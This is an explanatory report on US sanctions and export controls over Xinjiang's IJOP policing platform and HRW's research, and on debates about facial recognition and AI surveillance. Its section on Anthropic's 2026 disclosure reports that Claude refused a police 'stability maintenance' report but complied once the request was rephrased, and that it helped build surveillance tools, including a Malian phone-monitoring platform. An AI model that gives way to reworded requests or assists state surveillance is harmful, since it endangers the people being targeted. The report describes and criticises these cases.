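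Events in 2026 lend this explanation some support. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel had approved the listings the year before, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Diplomatic concerns can therefore delay a listing for many months after a panel approves it.

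The parallel is limited because the administration avoided conflict in 2026 by waiting, whereas in 2019 it went ahead during the week of the talks. It may have wanted leverage, or it may have treated Xinjiang as a separate matter. The 2019 rule's docket number, 190925-0044, seems to contain the date 25 September, so officials were probably preparing the rule at least two weeks before it appeared. Congress was also pressing for action, and the Senate had unanimously passed a bill on Uyghur human rights in September. The State Department announced visa restrictions on Chinese officials the day after the listing.

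Rivalry also poorly explains most of the names on the list, such as the Aksu police bureau, which does not compete with US technology companies. It could explain the timing, and perhaps why leading AI companies were attractive targets, but the committee still needed facts about abuses to list anyone on these grounds. HRW welcomed the decision without claiming credit for it. HRW's Sophie Richardson told Radio Free Asia that it was a significant move and that she hoped other governments would follow.

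### How the Treasury described the IJOP

In July 2020 the US Treasury imposed Global Magnitsky sanctions on Chen Quanguo, his former deputy Zhu Hailun, the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and two men who had led it, Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun. HRW had called for sanctions on Chen in its 2019 report, but it was not the first. In April 2018 the CECC had asked the US ambassador in Beijing to start collecting information for a possible case against Chen, and that August its chairs urged sanctions on senior officials.

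The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials*, names the IJOP, which the Commerce rules do not. Much of its description fits HRW's findings that the police use the system to track people and decide who might be a threat, and that some of those people end up in camps. However, the Treasury did not name HRW, and the same information was also available in the China Cables, which ICIJ had published in 2019.

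Two other Treasury statements do not match HRW's findings. The Treasury called the IJOP "one of the first examples of governments using AI for racial profiling" and, citing "press reporting", added that the technology "looks exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance". HRW had found that the system gathers data on everyone in Xinjiang and that its app ran mostly on simple rules about things like phones and electricity.

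The Treasury's wording almost certainly comes from an April 2019 New York Times report about a different technology. The report, in a passage reproduced by Best Practice AI, described facial recognition software in China's surveillance camera networks that "looks exclusively for Uighurs based on their appearance" and records their comings and goings. Experts told the newspaper that this was the first known case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling, a line also quoted in Think Digital Partners' *Chinese government starts using racist AI systems* (2019). The story was largely about places outside Xinjiang. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) summarised it as covering wealthy cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou, and a city in central China that had run 500,000 checks in one month on whether residents were Uyghurs. Its summary also says the software kept records of Uyghurs' "movements",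 the word the Treasury used.

The Treasury, or an article it relied on, seems to have mistakenly applied the description of that software to the IJOP. HRW had published an accurate account of the platform's coverage more than a year earlier, so whoever wrote this passage either had not consulted it or preferred the newspaper's version. The mistake does not undermine the sanctions, which rest on responsibility for mass detention and physical abuse, but the passage misstates how the discrimination works. A system that covers everyone can be used to discriminate without software that recognises ethnicity.

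### What the measures achieved

The sanctions froze any property that Chen and the others had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them. Rubio had argued in 2018 that such measures would hurt, because high-ranking Chinese officials like to travel and spend money in America. The Treasury did not identify any assets belonging to the four men, so its announcement does not show what they lost.

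The listing was most likely to hurt the companies by disrupting their supply of chips. In the month of the listing, CSIS expected it to "meaningfully impair" some of them, at least in the short term, because American firms dominated chip production. The damage would depend on how much stock a company held and how soon it could find other suppliers. The licence requirement was not a complete ban, although the presumption of denial brought it close to one for most goods.

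Officials and legislators had anticipated the limits at the 2018 hearing. Rubio called restrictions on particular buyers "easy to evade", because the Communist Party could have another Chinese buyer pass the goods on. Christino said that, at least for DNA analysis, the security services had plenty of ways to continue without American products. Currie added that China was trying to become technologically self-sufficient, which would weaken export controls of every kind. HRW's finding that surveillance in Xinjiang continued in 2026 partly supports their views, although it cannot show how much more the police would have done with unrestricted access to American technology.

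Rubio said he only wanted to keep American companies from taking part in the abuses and did not expect a ban to stop them. The Entity List is better suited to that narrower aim, but only for sales that American companies and their distributors can trace to a listed buyer.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its export controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it for a year in November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, days before it was due to end. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the US and China. The suspension does not take any company off the Entity List, but it leaves affiliates outside the wider controls unless they are listed separately.

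The bureau has meanwhile tightened other controls for reasons unrelated to Xinjiang. The Entity List was designed for goods and technology that change hands, but AI companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies whether or not those companies have worked for the Xinjiang police. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified it on national security grounds in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

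## The debate on facial recognition and state misuse of AI

In the Human Rights Watch release on the Aksu List, Wang called predictive policing platforms a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf". She meant that the platforms cannot really identify dangerous people, and that the government uses them to make mass detention look justified. Engineers could in principle fix the first problem by building better software, but better software would also make the detentions look more justified. People who draw lessons about AI from Xinjiang often disagree about which problem matters more.

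Most of Wang's other statements concern the state's power over people. In the February 2018 release, she said that HRW could show for the first time how big data and predictive policing violated people's privacy and helped Chinese officials detain them arbitrarily (Human Rights Watch, 2018). In a 2022 New York Times story reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, she described an "invisible cage of technology" and said that groups already facing severe discrimination bore the brunt of it.

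Wang also wrote for a wider public. In 2019 she and Kenneth Roth, then HRW's executive director, published "Data Leviathan", an essay on Chinese surveillance that Roth later recalled in The New York Review of Books. In a 2021 Foreign Affairs essay, which Human Rights Watch (2021) republished, she described Xinjiang as one end of a spectrum of control across China. She warned that Chinese surveillance technology, by then in use from Ecuador to Kyrgyzstan, carried the Chinese state's values.

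Much of her advice in that essay was for the US government, which she thought should reform its own surveillance laws and consider banning police use of facial recognition. She criticized "vaguely formulated notions of 'ethics'", such as the OECD's AI principles, and wanted binding rules that would hold technology companies to human rights standards. That year she was one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", according to Human Rights Watch.

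Her recent statements have been broader. When HRW released its World Report 2026, she said that the Chinese government was deepening its crackdown on basic freedoms and that other governments had largely failed to counter its threats to the international human rights system. These remarks, quoted in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, were not about AI. She had a more direct part in the AI debate as an external reviewer of *The party's AI* (Robin, Attrill and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) study of how China's new AI systems affect human rights, published in November 2025.

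### Universities, journals and suppliers

In May 2019, HRW asked governments to keep state-run universities from working with companies linked to the abuses. In October 2019, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a private university, announced a review of its AI research partnership with SenseTime, just after the US government put the company on the Entity List. MIT was therefore responding to the listing, and HRW's appeal was separate. In early 2020, MIT ended another collaboration with iFlytek, whose work for police HRW had described in 2017.

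Yves Moreau, a Belgian engineer, and other critics asked publishers to re-examine published papers that tested whether software could tell Uyghur faces from those of other ethnic groups, or that analysed Uyghurs' DNA. Nature covered the dispute over faces in a November 2020 feature on the ethics of facial recognition research. The critics' main concern was consent, because people whom the police can send to a camp cannot freely refuse a blood sample. HRW's 2017 research on compulsory DNA collection supports this reasoning, although a journal also needs evidence about the people in the particular study. In February 2024, Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine retracted 18 papers by researchers in China over doubts about consent, though anyone can still use the methods they describe.

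HRW named Western contributors, including Thermo Fisher and a Yale geneticist who had worked with Chinese police scientists. Thermo Fisher said in February 2019 that it would stop selling DNA sequencers in Xinjiang. In an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), the Associated Press made the much wider accusation that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years. It reported that they had sold billions of dollars of technology to police, government bodies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the media.

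Suppliers do not all bear the same responsibility. A company that adapts a product for the Xinjiang police can foresee how they will use it, while one that offers general-purpose code on a public platform, as Megvii did with Face++, may not know who has copied it. The warnings that the Associated Press described make it harder for companies to excuse later sales by claiming ignorance.

Companies also gain from police work, which makes it hard to separate their commercial research from surveillance. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* presents research by the economists Noam Yuchtman and David Yang on a feedback loop between state surveillance and facial recognition companies. In *China's security state sells an AI dream*, the New York Times reporter Vivian Wang (not the HRW researcher Maya Wang) cites an analysis published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which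 found that companies with public security contracts later developed more new commercial products than companies without them. At a police technology conference she attended in Beijing in 2025, the head of iFlytek's police department said police reports were particularly valuable to the company because there were so many of them. A university that works only with such a company's commercial side may still be using technology that police data helped to improve.

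Suppliers can also slow surveillance by withholding technology. Several presenters at the conference acknowledged that US export restrictions had made their plans harder to carry out, but promised to overcome the restrictions with Chinese alternatives. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports on research into a Chinese company that struggled to develop predictive surveillance under the restrictions.

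### Whether Xinjiang is a Chinese exception

The role of Western suppliers is one reason to doubt that surveillance in Xinjiang is a purely Chinese problem. Human Rights Watch (2022) took up this point in an essay criticising the US government for presenting its own technology as a democratic alternative to China's. American mass surveillance, which the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed, had inspired people in China's police and military. Companies in the United States could buy sensitive data about almost any American from commercial brokers, and police in American cities were making more use of facial recognition, particularly in heavily policed communities of colour. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison with British police use of facial recognition.

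Yet HRW also wrote in the 2022 essay that the depth and intrusiveness of China's surveillance "may be unprecedented in modern history". Vivian Wang's report likewise mentioned criticism of the New York police for their often undisclosed tracking technology, but called the scale and sophistication of China's apparatus unparalleled. Both points can be true because governments with similar tools can face very different limits on using them. An American arrested after a false face match can hire a lawyer and go to court. Administrative officials alone decided to detain the people on the Aksu List, who had no lawyer and no trial. The comparison with democracies is a good argument for regulating these tools everywhere, but the two situations are not equivalent.

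Other writers worry that China is exporting its methods. Scharre (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, said that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology. He was more troubled by the export of Chinese-style laws and norms for governing the internet. Wang, who had made a related argument in 2021, shared concerns from both sides of this debate. She thought that Chinese technology was spreading an authoritarian model and that the United States had damaged its own case against it. The number of countries that buy Chinese equipment cannot establish how far the model has spread, because a buyer can regulate that equipment strictly, and governments can also use American equipment without any rules.

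### Xinjiang in writing on AI safety

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry on surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang that reproduces the summary of Human Rights Watch's 2019 app report. The entry is clear evidence that people who study AI harms used Wang's work. But the summary leaves out her finding that the app ran mostly on simple rules, so someone who reads only the entry could easily assume that advanced AI was choosing the detainees.

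The format also fits Xinjiang awkwardly. The database is inspired by aviation, where investigators study accidents so that engineers can prevent the next one, but the Xinjiang police were using the IJOP for its intended purpose.

In December 2025, *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article in ASPI's magazine The Strategist, made a similar objection to the usual meaning of "AI safety". It says companies in Silicon Valley use the term for systems that reflect human values and protect people's well-being. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is unsafe by that definition, but the definition does not focus on abuse by governments. The article uses China as a warning to democracies and draws on *The party's AI*, a study that Wang reviewed. Its documented link to her is therefore through her expert advice, not the app report.

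### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that several governments, or people apparently working for them, had used its model Claude for surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) details the cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) covered the findings.

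One operation targeted Uyghurs in Syria. The operator took messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and had Claude turn them into structured profiles in Chinese that identified people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic thought that using those relatives to pressure them would need help from China's domestic security services. Claude then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies, so someone who knew no Arabic could try to recruit informants over several days.

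Ordinary security concerns might explain a government's interest in some of the targets, who were Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army, but they do not explain the operator's plans to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad. Anthropic concluded that the operator was aligned with the Chinese government, but had low confidence in its more specific judgement that the operator was a contractor for state security.

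Other cases were closer to routine police work. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A police academy student used it to help name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the government or summoning them for interrogation. A state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for its briefings and asked about venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

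Anthropic did not connect any of these cases to the IJOP, and its account of the Syrian operation does not cite HRW's Xinjiang research. It cites HRW only on abuses by Mali's security services. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the New York-based group Human Rights in China, treated the Chinese cases as part of a wider concern about AI surveillance.

The Malian case nevertheless resembles the IJOP more than any of the others. Anthropic found that one consultant had used Claude to build a platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. It can flag people who use encryption or VPNs, put individuals on location-based watch lists and match them against the national biometric register. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number. Nothing suggests that the consultant copied Xinjiang,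 but the case weakens the idea that such systems spread mainly through Chinese exports, because the consultant used an American model.

The disclosure also suggests that AI could remove one of the IJOP's practical limits, its dependence on overworked officials. Anthropic described a Chinese religious affairs unit that had once needed many teams of analysts and now produced thousands of investigations a month from a single office with an AI assistant. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) similarly argues that a Chinese law forbidding, among other things, teaching children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity is so broad that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce it.

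### Whether more accurate software would do less harm

Much criticism of facial recognition in democracies concerns errors. If software confuses dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones, the police will stop more innocent black people, and developers can reduce that harm with better training data. In Xinjiang, however, many of the flags that HRW documented were correct. Ms. T, on the Aksu List, really had received calls from a foreign number, and a more accurate IJOP would have found more people like her.

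Better data could have helped some people. The official who accused Aylin's mother of lying about when she got her phone number may have had the wrong date. A defender of predictive policing could also argue that the government chose bad warning signs, and that a system built to predict violence would not flag people like Ms. T.

Identifying people who are planning violence is difficult because they are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang were planning violence, and that software could identify 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 of the 1,000, along with about 130,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be dangerous. These error rates are invented, and they are generous given how little data there is on something so rare. The authorities would decide how to treat the 130,000,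 and could do anything from asking each of them a few questions to sending them all to camps.

Surveillance can also control people without being accurate. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Vivian Wang that it need not be very accurate or effective "to have the desired effect". People who believe they are being watched will avoid doing anything the government might dislike. This works only while they believe it, but the mass detentions gave people in Xinjiang strong reasons to be careful.

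On this evidence, Wang's criticism of the government matters more than her criticism of the software. Bad data and careless officials added to the harm, but the government had decided that praying, travelling or phoning abroad could justify detention, and greater accuracy would have helped it detain people on those grounds.

Engineers still have some influence because they can design a system to refuse requests. Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas in the Syrian operation. It also refused to produce a weekly "stability maintenance" report for the Chinese police, but complied after the user rephrased the request. In two linked Iranian operations, it refused explicit profiling requests but helped with many of the surveillance tools. Refusals also stop mattering once a state has what it needs. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, but the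 platform runs on the customer's own computers with a local model, so the ban did not shut it down.

### What a ban on facial recognition would change

HRW repeated in 2022 that Congress should consider banning police use of facial recognition. A similar ban in Xinjiang would have removed only part of the IJOP, because most of the triggers HRW found came from other data, such as phone and electricity records.

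According to HRW's 2022 essay, one type of data matters little by itself. A person might fool facial recognition with a 3D-printed mask, but the police can also follow the person's phone, or use voice, DNA or gait. Software can search video for a red umbrella without recognising any face. The national identity number links much of this data, because people must give it to use many services and the police can then compile records under it. At the 2025 conference in Beijing, one company was still promoting electricity meters that could flag abnormal use, which HRW had found as a trigger in the app's 2017 code.

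A ban could still be worthwhile for other reasons. People can't leave their faces at home as they can their phones, and cameras can identify them from a distance without their cooperation. Police can also quickly add facial recognition to cameras they already have, as they did in Hong Kong. On 16 November 2026, Hong Kong police switched it on across their SmartView camera network, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026). They will keep face data for up to 180 days and plan to have 60,000 cameras by 2028. The police commissioner said they would not use the system casually, but critics say the city has no clear rules for AI in policing.

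Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Its preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which HRW had also invoked against the IJOP. The Act's text mentions neither HRW nor Xinjiang, so it gives no sign that the research influenced the ban.

The ban might not cover a system like the one HRW described. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the app's instruction to investigate anyone driving another person's car looks like such a rule. Officials in Xinjiang also weighed the IJOP's flags against other information, so a government could argue that it did not rely "solely" on profiling. The Act also does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for national security, and the Chinese government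 justifies its surveillance in Xinjiang on national security grounds. Limits on what data the police may collect and combine, and on detention without trial, would apply however simple the software was.
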